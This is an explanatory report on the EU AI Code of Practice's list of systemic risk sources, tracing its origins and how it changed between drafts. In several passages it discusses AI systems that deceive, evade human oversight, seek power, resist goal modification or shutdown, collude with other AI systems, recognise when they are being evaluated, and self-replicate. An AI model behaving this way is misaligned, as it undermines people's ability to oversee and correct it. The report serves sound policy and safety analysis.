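# Model capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of systemic risk in the EU Code of Practice

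## What is the Code of Practice, and what does it call a source of systemic risk?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is meant to help them comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (10 July 2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning any company or body that develops one and places it on the EU market. The third, the Safety and Security Chapter ("the Code" from here on), concerns only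 the few providers whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk", a legal term for certain large-scale harms.

To manage a systemic risk, providers need to know where it might come from. An appendix to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sorts the possible sources into three groups: what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities), and the configuration and setting in which it operates (its affordances, together with some other sources).

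### Which models, and which duties

The Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. Most such models carry no systemic risk in the legal sense. Article 51 of the Act sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of July 2026, shows no amendment to either. Under the first, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Under the second, the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

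"High-impact" capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the bar rises as the best models improve. The law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). That threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it by delegated act, for instance because better algorithms or hardware have made it a poor guide. To contest the presumption, a provider must argue from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite the compute used (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

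The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rules apply to companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market. "Placing on the market" covers access through an API, a download, a cloud service or integration into an application.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. A model that lets many people attack hospital computer networks might meet this definition, but a chatbot that gives one customer bad tax advice does not.

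The law described so far is mostly about capability, and nothing in the text of Article 51 depends on a model's tendencies. Tendencies become relevant through the duties placed on providers. Article 55(1), reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attack. Finally, it must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers.

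Under the second duty, in point (b), providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources", which may lie in the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. This phrase is the legal basis for everything in the Code about capabilities, propensities and affordances. A provider that tests for a harmful outcome without examining what could produce it meets only part of the requirement. Article 55 does not list the sources. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions some factors, and the Code's drafters wrote a much longer list.

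### What a signature commits a provider to

Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Every provider of a model with systemic risk must therefore look at the sources of that risk, but only signatories have committed to the Code's particular list of sources.

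In return, signatories get more predictable enforcement. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and the Commission has said that for signatories it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. This falls short of a safe harbour. The Code's Objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could follow every step of the Code and still be found to have missed something Article 55 requires, although the Commission's stated focus makes this less likely.

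The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, and has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The first count, reported in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), was some 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. Meta had announced beforehand that it would not sign. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies will use the appendix on risk sources, because the Commission describes the Safety and Security Chapter as relevant to a small number of providers, and signatories whose models it doesn't cover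 have nothing to assess under it.

The regime ran without penalties for its first year. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says the rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for models that already existed. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. Fines are for infringements of the Act, so overlooking an entry in the Code's appendix is not an offence in itself, though the omission could be evidence that a provider had failed in its duty under Article 55.

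The AI Office began to use its powers within weeks, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that in November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest signatories. It asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also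 asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### The four parts of Appendix 1

The four parts of the Code's Appendix 1 describe what to look for. Signatories use them in the process set out in Measure 2.1, and they are easiest to understand in the order that process uses them.

A signatory starts with Appendix 1.1, which names five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, concentration of power, non-human welfare, and child sexual abuse material. The signatory uses these to list the risks its model might pose.

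Appendix 1.2 sets out the characteristics of the risks on that list. Three are essential and repeat the conditions of Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. Six others are contributing characteristics: the risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with the model's reach, materialise faster than anyone can respond, trigger other risks, be hard or impossible to reverse, or allow a few actors or events to cause disproportionate damage.

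Suppose a provider has put "damage to democratic processes" on its list of risks. After considering how fast such damage could happen and whether it could be undone, the provider looks at what might cause it. The model may be good at persuading people (a capability), it may tend to produce misinformation (a propensity), and it may have hundreds of millions of users (a fact about its circumstances). Appendix 1.3 lists all three kinds of source. The provider then uses this analysis to decide whether the risk is a systemic risk stemming from its model.

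For four risks that decision is already made. Appendix 1.4 specifies them, and every signatory must include them among its identified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical systems.
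- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

On a literal reading of Measure 2.1, signatories deciding whether a risk is systemic use the list of sources only for risks outside these four. Sources still matter for the four, because a signatory must work out scenarios in which each risk could materialise and must test the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances for each. The entry on loss of control mentions several possible sources of that risk, including misalignment, self-replication and deception.

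### What counts as a source

The Code's Glossary defines a systemic risk source as a factor that "might give rise to systemic risk", alone or "in combination with other factors". A factor can therefore qualify even if it never causes harm, or could do so only alongside others. A worn brake cable on a bicycle is a source of risk in this sense. Whether it hurts anyone depends on the hill and the rider, but a mechanic would still want to know about it.

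The Glossary defines "deception" and "near miss" but not capability, propensity or affordance, even though the Code defines a "similar model" as one with materially similar "capabilities, propensities, and affordances". Readers have to infer what the three terms mean from the short introductions to the three lists and from how the Code uses the words elsewhere.

The Code explains *capabilities* the least. It introduces the list with "Model capabilities include" and never defines the term there. The Glossary suggests a meaning in its entry on model elicitation, the technical work of drawing out a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range it can likely attain. A capability is then what a model can do when someone prompts, equips and tests it properly, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. For example, an office assistant built on a language model may be able to translate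 a contract into Finnish even if nobody at the firm has ever asked it to.

The Code comes closest to properly defining *propensities*, which "encompass inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". For example, the same office assistant has a propensity if it often makes up a reference when it cannot find a real one. The wording does not require the model to have a motive or intention.

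The Code lists *affordances* together with "other systemic risk sources", and the list's introduction describes both as including a model's configuration, its properties, and the context in which its provider puts it on the market. Access to tools is the clearest example. Once someone connects the office assistant to the firm's email account, it can send messages as well as draft them, so an invented reference can reach a thousand clients before anyone checks it, even though the model's tendency has not changed. The list does not mark which entries are affordances and which are "other" sources, and the opening sentence of Appendix 1.3 includes "contextual factors" as a further category, so it is unclear exactly what counts as an affordance.

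The Code applies to general-purpose models and leaves AI systems, the finished products built on them, to other rules. This third list still fits in a chapter about models, because signatories recognise in one of the Code's recitals that a risk assessment should include the system architecture, other software and computing resources that a model can foreseeably be used with, since these influence its effects. For risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones and their counterparts with few or no safety mitigations.

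The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources, 37 entries in all. The drafters called them "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources". Because the lists are non-exhaustive, a provider that finds no danger in any of the 37 entries must still consider other sources. Signatories should not drop inconvenient entries either, because the Glossary treats a set introduced by "including", or a grammatical variant such as "include", as a minimum. Because the sources are only potential, listing one does not establish that a given model is dangerous. For example, one of the 14 capabilities is processing text, images and audio, and a provider whose model can do this should ask what risks the ability could contribute to.

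Which of the three lists a provider puts a factor in makes little difference to whether it must consider that factor, because all three are used to identify systemic risks. The choice matters more later, when the provider sets risk tiers, the measurable levels it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These tiers must refer to capabilities, but referring to propensities is optional.

No amendment to Appendix 1.3, and no AI Office guidance on how to read it, had come to light by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal with questions such as when a model counts as general-purpose and when it carries systemic risk. The closest thing to an official commentary on the Code is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October.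 It covers only Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, interpreting the commitment's wording, context and purpose to produce recommendations and a checklist. For Appendix 1, signatories have only the Code's own rule of interpretation, under which they are to resolve doubts by reading it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

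## Where does the division into capabilities, propensities and affordances come from?

The appendix that lists the Code's 37 risk sources cites no research, so anyone tracing its origins has to rely on wording, dates and the people involved. The idea of a "risk source" very probably comes from risk-management standards. Many of the individual entries come from the AI Act, which the Code names as their source. The grouping into capabilities, propensities and affordances appears in neither the standards nor the Act. The most similar groupings are in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

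### The idea of a risk source

ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk management. Its 2018 edition defines a risk source as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". The definition in the Code's Glossary is nearly identical, except that it uses "factor" instead of "element" and "might" instead of "has the potential to", and refers to systemic risk rather than risk in general.

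At least one other Glossary definition nearly copies ISO 31000. The standard describes risk management as coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk. The *Code of Practice* (2025) defines systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". The Glossary doesn't cite the standard, but two such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the definitions very likely come from it.

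The drafters could also have encountered the definition second-hand. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues used the same words in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of AI risks published in October 2024. They wrote it for people drafting standards and codes of practice, and put it in the public domain so that anyone could copy from it. The first draft of the Code followed on 14 November, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

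The concept of a risk source became narrower between ISO 31000 and the Code. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a risk source in the Code can only be a source of harm.

The concept of a risk source remained broad. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that it can include things people do or fail to do, and even inadequate safety measures. This helps to explain why the Code lists items such as "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" next to a model's ability to conduct cyber-attacks.

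Nothing in this tradition requires three groups, however, and two catalogues show other ways the drafters could have organised the same material. Gipiškis and colleagues arranged theirs mostly by stage and topic, with sections on model development, evaluation, attacks, AI agents, deployment and cybersecurity. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources, including gaps in knowledge and unclear responsibility for harm. It is dated 22 November 2024, eight days after the first draft, so it is parallel work rather than an influence on that draft.

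### What the drafters took from the AI Act

The Code cites Recital 110 of the AI Act as legal text for both its commitment on identifying risks and its appendix on sources of risk. The recital mentions the factors in running prose, and many of them have an obvious counterpart in one of the Code's three lists. The table below compares the wording in the European Commission's *Recital 110* with the most similar entries in the Code.

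| Wording in Recital 110 | Entry in the Code | List in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| "model reach" | number of business users and end-users | affordances and other sources |
| "model reliability" | lack of performance reliability | propensities |
| "model fairness" | discriminatory bias | propensities |
| "model security" | vulnerability to model exfiltration; lack of infrastructure security | affordances and other sources |
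| "level of autonomy" | capabilities to operate autonomously; level of human oversight | capabilities; affordances and other sources |
| "access to tools" | capabilities to use tools; access to tools | capabilities; affordances and other sources |
| "novel or combined modalities" | capabilities to process multiple modalities | capabilities |
| "release and distribution strategies" | the same words | affordances and other sources |
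| "potential to remove guardrails" | vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails | affordances and other sources |
| "alignment with human intent" | misalignment with human intent | propensities |
| "self-replicating" | capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment | capabilities |
| "offensive cyber capabilities" | the same words | capabilities |
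| "capacity to control physical systems" | capabilities to control physical systems | capabilities |

The drafters sorted the recital's factors into groups and split two of them. "Level of autonomy" became both a capability (the model can operate autonomously) and a circumstance (people leave it to work with little oversight). "Access to tools" also has a counterpart among the capabilities, since a model may be able to use a web browser that its provider never gives it. The recital doesn't distinguish between what a model can do and the circumstances of its use, and it doesn't contain the words "propensity" and "affordance".

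Several entries have no clear counterpart in the recital. They include long-horizon planning, self-reasoning, evading human oversight, "power-seeking", "colluding" with other AI systems, and lawlessness. Most of these are familiar topics in alignment research.

The Act also reflects that research. Recital 110 attributes some of its concerns to "international approaches", including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Some ideas from alignment research may therefore have reached the Code both through the Act and through the drafters' own reading.

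### Dangerous capabilities and the propensity to use them

The separation of capability from propensity has a clear precedent in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). The paper proposed that developers of the most advanced models test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and "whether it has the propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities". It called tests of the second kind alignment evaluations. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and non-profit organisations. The paper dealt with harm on an extreme scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

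The reason for testing both capabilities and propensities is that such harm could come about in two ways. A person might misuse a capable model, for instance to plan a cyber-attack, or the model might use its abilities harmfully without anyone asking it to. Both cases require a dangerous capability, but a harmful propensity matters only in the second.

Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested a simple heuristic, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Before deploying such a model, developers would need strong controls against misuse and strong assurance about how it would behave. The Code similarly prioritises capabilities, in that its risk tiers must refer to capabilities but may also refer to propensities.

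They also expected alignment to be harder to test. If a language model states in a test that it does not object to being shut down, that is weak evidence about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. Eight have a close equivalent among the Code's capabilities, sometimes under another name or combined with another item. Political strategy has a partial match in the Code's entry for "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", since Shevlane and colleagues' example of it was a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on world affairs.

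They deliberately left out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet and understanding text. The Code includes two such abilities, using tools and processing several modalities, and both have a counterpart in Recital 110. Its capability list therefore looks like a merger of the two texts.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted propensity tests to check whether a model pursues long-term goals of its own, engages in "power-seeking", resists shutdown, or colludes with other AI systems against human interests. The Code's propensities include "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding". But the Code uses "propensity" more broadly, to cover poor reliability and a tendency to "hallucinate" as well. Shevlane and colleagues set aside the risk that a model does an important task badly, because existing tests of accuracy already dealt with it.

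An appendix to the paper also lists variables that a developer can adjust and that affect how risky a deployment is, including the number of users, the tools available, how long a chain of actions the model can take, how closely the provider monitors outputs, and whether users can fine-tune the model. Most of these reappear in some form in the Code's third list, which covers affordances and other sources of risk. Shevlane and colleagues treated them as safety controls, but the Code treats them as possible causes of risk.

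The vocabulary was in wide use by the time drafting began. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) had a section on "dangerous capabilities" and credited the term's definition to Shevlane and colleagues. *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, a summary of the first draft by the law firm RPC, mentions "dangerous model capabilities" and "dangerous model propensities", followed by inputs, configurations and contextual elements that may increase risk. So the drafters had the basic division in November 2024, although they later changed the wording. The division probably comes directly from Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper, given how many items match, but the Code doesn't acknowledge this.

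### How affordances joined the other two

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* uses all three terms together. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, posted it as a preprint in January 2024, ten months before the Code's first draft. The paper starts from the effects an AI system has on the world and works backwards through the causes. The immediate cause of an effect is the system's behaviour, which depends on the system's capabilities, its propensities and the affordances available to it.

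Sharkey and colleagues define affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to a system, such as an internet connection. A propensity is the system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. Their example is GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, which had the capability to write offensive content but a propensity not to. It usually refused, but would produce such content when users tricked it with a "jailbreak". For tests of propensities, Sharkey and colleagues refer to Shevlane and colleagues' alignment evaluations.

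They then divide capabilities into three kinds, according to the affordances involved:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

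Suppose a model cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided but can browse the web. Six-digit addition is outside its contextual capabilities. It could, however, find an online calculator, so the task is within its reachable capabilities. If someone disconnects the model from the internet, both browsing and the sum drop out of reach, although its absolute capabilities haven't changed. In set notation:

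contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

Adding affordances enlarges the two smaller sets but not the largest. A model that passed its safety tests can therefore become more dangerous without further training if someone connects it to another system. Sharkey and colleagues concluded that any decision to expand a system's affordances should be audited. The Code has a milder version of this idea. It mentions affordances as one way to define the trigger points at which signatories run additional light tests.

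The framework also anticipates what the Code lists under this heading. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a system's affordances depend on how widely it is distributed, what interfaces and supporting software it has, whether it learns while connected to the world, and what guardrails surround it. Wider distribution includes cases where the model is stolen or escapes from the developer's servers. The Code likewise has entries on users, release strategies, tools, guardrails and exfiltration.

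Apollo's framework is a likely source, perhaps the most likely, for the word "affordances" in the Code, because it predates the Code and uses the same three terms. But the drafters did not adopt its distinction between absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities, and the Code uses "capabilities" for all of them.

James J. Gibson, an American psychologist of perception, coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad, and gave his fullest account in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). For example, a rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. Knee height differs between an adult and a toddler, so the affordance depends on the animal as well as the surface. Donald Norman brought the term to designers in *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), which gives the example of a flat plate on a door that affords pushing. William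 Gaver applied the term to computer interfaces in 1991.

Apollo's usage is fairly close to Gibson's, with the AI system in place of the animal. The Code departs further from Gibson. Its list of "model affordances" and other sources of systemic risk includes the model's own configuration and properties, so the term no longer refers only to surroundings. The list also mixes opportunities for the model, such as access to tools, with opportunities for other people. Poorly protected model files, for example, make it easier for a thief to steal the model, which Gibson would have called an affordance for the thief.

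Later papers on AI take the term "affordance" from different sources. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts and credits Apollo's definition, giving email access and the power to create cloud accounts as examples. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) takes the term from Gaver and applies it to the components and design of an AI agent, but treats executing code as a capability. Both papers came out after the Code, so neither influenced it. They show that the term is used in two senses, both of which fit the Code's list.

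### Where particular terms came from

"Self-reasoning" is easier to trace because the term is unusual. Shevlane and colleagues had used "situational awareness" to mean that a model knows it is a model and can tell training, testing and deployment apart. Google used the same label in *Gemini* for tests of whether its models could reason about the infrastructure around them and modify it when they had an incentive to. Without hints, those early models generally failed to notice opportunities to do so.

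The label changed in 2024, when Mary Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Phuong's team tested Gemini models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents. The Code's entry on self-reasoning combines the older and newer ideas, covering a model's ability to reason about itself, its implementation or its environment, and its ability to recognise an evaluation. Phuong, the lead author, had also worked on the 2023 paper with Shevlane. The Code's term probably comes from this group, directly or through others who had adopted it.

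"Power-seeking" has a longer history. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and keep their goals from being changed, because doing so would help them achieve the goal. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Joe Carlsmith examined it premise by premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The Code puts goal-pursuing, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking in one entry, perhaps because the drafters had this argument in mind, in which all three have the same cause.

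The immediate source may again have been Shevlane and colleagues. Their 2023 paper cites Carlsmith on the disempowerment of humanity, and technical papers by Turner and colleagues (2021) and by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) on power-seeking. These citations document the paper's link to the earlier works, while its link to the Code is only likely.

The Code's "lawlessness" resembles an earlier proposal for "law-following AI", but the resemblance is the only evidence of a link. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, began arguing for the proposal in 2022 and published a full article with three co-authors in 2025. An AI system is not a legal person, so it has no legal duties to break. One way to address this problem is to ask what the law would require of a human in the system's position. The Code does this by referring to "legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons". The idea was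 available before the drafting began, but the full article is too close in time to the Code to establish who influenced whom.

The two entries on relations between AI systems, "colluding" and "mis-coordination or conflict", match the vocabulary of cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems can work together and with people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) set out the field's agenda. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., February 2025) named three ways for groups of AI systems to fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The Code names the same three, but the report came out three months after the Code's first draft, so it could have influenced only later versions. Collusion was already on Shevlane et al.'s list in 2023, so the report isn't needed to explain that entry.

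### The people who drafted it

Two of Shevlane's co-authors connect the Code directly to this research. The Code names Yoshua Bengio as chair of Working Group 3 and Markus Anderljung as a vice-chair of Working Group 4. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, their groups dealt with technical and governance measures to reduce risk, while Working Group 2 was responsible for assessing risk. Neither of them led Working Group 2, which Matthias Samwald chaired, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs.

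This makes the connection weaker but does not rule it out. All nine chairs and vice-chairs signed a joint statement as the people responsible for the chapter, and two of them very likely discussed a distinction they had helped to introduce. None of Apollo's eight authors was a chair or vice-chair, but the drafters could still have taken Apollo's terms from their reading or from stakeholders' feedback.

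These differences in evidence could matter in a dispute over an undefined term. A provider that relies on Recital 110 to interpret an entry can cite the Code's own reference to it, whereas a provider that relies on Apollo's definition of an affordance can cite only similar wording and an order of dates that makes it plausible the Code drew on that definition.

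## How did the list of sources change from the first draft to the final Code?

The drafters published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The Commission expected a third draft in the week of 17 February 2025, but it came out on 11 March (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The final Code was due by 2 May and came out on 10 July.

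Over those eight months the list of sources grew from 25 entries to 29 and then to 37, counting each bullet point or numbered item as one entry. The list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic shrank from six to five and then to four. Some of what the drafters removed from the list of risks ended up among the sources.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states the commitments in one document and the detailed measures in separate ones. The main document has no list of sources, so the table below compares the first, second and final texts. A change in the last column may therefore date from March or July 2025.

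### The entries compared

The middle column comes from the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024). "Affordance" in the table means any entry in the third list. That list was first headed "Model affordances and socio-technical context", then "Model affordances and deployment context" in December, and finally "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The table leaves out entries that changed little, such as long-horizon planning.

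| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks and weapons | one capability | one capability | two capabilities |
| Infringing fundamental rights | none | none | capability |
| Ability to deceive | capability | dropped | capability |
| Tendency to deceive | propensity | propensity, with "deceive" in quotation marks | example of a tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways |
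| Scalability | capability | capability | affordance |
| Modalities | affordance | affordance | capability |
| Self-knowledge | "situational awareness" | "self-reasoning", including self-modification | "self-reasoning", including knowing that an evaluation is under way |
| Modifying itself or its environment | no separate mention | part of self-reasoning | part of the entry on self-replication |
| Automating AI research | a systemic risk | capability | capability |
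| Evading human oversight | none | example under a systemic risk | capability |
| Tools | access is an affordance | access is an affordance | access is an affordance, use is a capability |
| Physical systems | none | access is an affordance | access is an affordance, control is a capability |
| Misalignment | one propensity | one propensity | two propensities (intent and values) |
| Making things up | "confabulation" | "hallucinate" | "hallucinate", plus producing misinformation and obscuring sources |
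| Security | part of a propensity, with reliability | part of a propensity, with reliability | affordance (infrastructure security) |
| Lawlessness | none | propensity | propensity |
| Mis-coordination or conflict between AI systems | none | propensity | propensity |
| Interactions with other AI systems | none | affordance | affordance |
| Technology readiness | affordance | affordance | dropped |
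| Feedback loops in data and outputs | affordance | dropped | none |
| Model limitations and failures | none | affordance | dropped |
| Inappropriate use of the model | none | none | affordance |

The list of capabilities grew from seven entries to 14 after December, but only one addition covered a wholly new subject, capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. The drafters created two more by splitting old entries and moved modalities from the third list. The new entries on using tools and controlling physical systems are counterparts to existing entries about access. Evading human oversight, also a new entry, had been an example in the description of a systemic risk.

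Modalities moved from the circumstances to the capabilities, and scalability moved the other way. There is a reasonable case for both changes. In the early drafts, "modalities" referred to how a provider configures a model, such as whether it accepts images. The final entry covers the model's ability to process several modalities, which it may have even if the provider has switched some of them off. Scalability had shared an entry with autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks, but it fits better among the circumstances because running ten thousand copies of a model at once depends largely on how much hardware somebody has.

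The December draft's entry on self-reasoning covered a model's ability to reason about its environment, including its own implementation, and its ability to modify them. The final Code limits self-reasoning to what the model can work out, and groups modifying the implementation environment with self-replication and self-improvement. The self-reasoning entry now also includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. A provider that finds this ability has a reason to doubt the model's other test results, whereas self-modification is a direct safety concern.

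The December draft described evading oversight as a model *behaviour* that could contribute to the risk of losing human oversight. The final Code, published in July, lists it as a *capability*, so a provider now has to ask whether its model could evade oversight, even if it has never seen the model try.

The treatment of deception changed in the most complicated way. The first draft listed deception twice, as a capability and as a propensity. In December the drafters removed the capability and kept only the propensity, which would have made it easy to overlook a model that deceives people skilfully when a fraudster asks it to but never does so otherwise. The final Code restores the capability. It also replaces the separate propensity to deceive with a broader tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, with manipulation and deception as examples. That wording is very close to Shevlane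 and colleagues' 2023 description of propensity, so the final text is closer to its probable origin than the first draft was.

"Technology readiness", meaning how mature a technology is in a given application, disappeared after December. So did "model limitations, inadequacies, or potential failures", which appeared in only one of the three texts in the table. The closest replacement for the latter is inappropriate use, with the example of using a model for applications that do not match its capabilities or propensities. This is arguably an improvement, because every model has limitations, and a model that is poor at reading X-rays does no harm until a hospital relies on it to read them.

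### Why "dangerous" left the headings

In the first draft, published in November 2024, the first two lists were headed "Dangerous model capabilities" and "Dangerous model propensities", though the drafters acknowledged that many of these capabilities were also important for beneficial uses. In the second draft they removed "dangerous" from both headings and added that having these capabilities "does not necessarily mean that the model poses systemic risk". They explained in a note on the changes that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", but that signatories should consider them when analysing risks.

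The old label mattered because, under the first draft, signatories would have sorted the dangerous capabilities, dangerous propensities and other sources they identified into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to mark the point at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Long-horizon planning was listed as a dangerous capability, but any model that can organise a building project has some of it. A provider could therefore have had to set an intolerable level for an ability that its customers were paying for.

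In December the drafters attached the tiers to risks instead. Signatories would define tiers for each systemic risk they identified, for example in terms of capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, or the scale and type of use. Propensities were missing from those examples and are optional in the final Code. A harmful tendency that required its own tier in November 2024 therefore no longer had to appear in any tier by July 2025. Anyone who thinks a model's tendencies matter as much as its abilities would consider this a bigger loss than the removal of the word "dangerous".

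The definition of a source also became less strict. The first two drafts defined sources as elements that "alone or in combination give rise to risks", with examples including events, components, and actors with their intentions. The final definition replaces "give rise" with "might give rise".

The drafters made the language about models less alarming, but they also made the signatories' duty to consider the sources firmer. The first draft had signatories "consider the below particularly relevant", which reads more like a shared opinion than a task. The second draft had them "commit to considering" the listed sources.

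### From analysing risks to finding them

The drafters also changed when signatories use the list of sources. In the first draft, a signatory identified risks mainly from the fixed list of systemic risks. It could refer to other parts of the taxonomy, including the sources, but did not have to. At the later analysis stage, the signatory worked out the pathways by which its model could produce each risk. It then had to map capabilities, propensities and other sources to those pathways and provide an indicator for each.

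The second draft kept this order. It placed the sources under Commitment 8, on risk analysis. For risk identification, under Commitment 7, signatories had a separate set of considerations, such as how fast a harm could materialise and whether anyone could reverse it.

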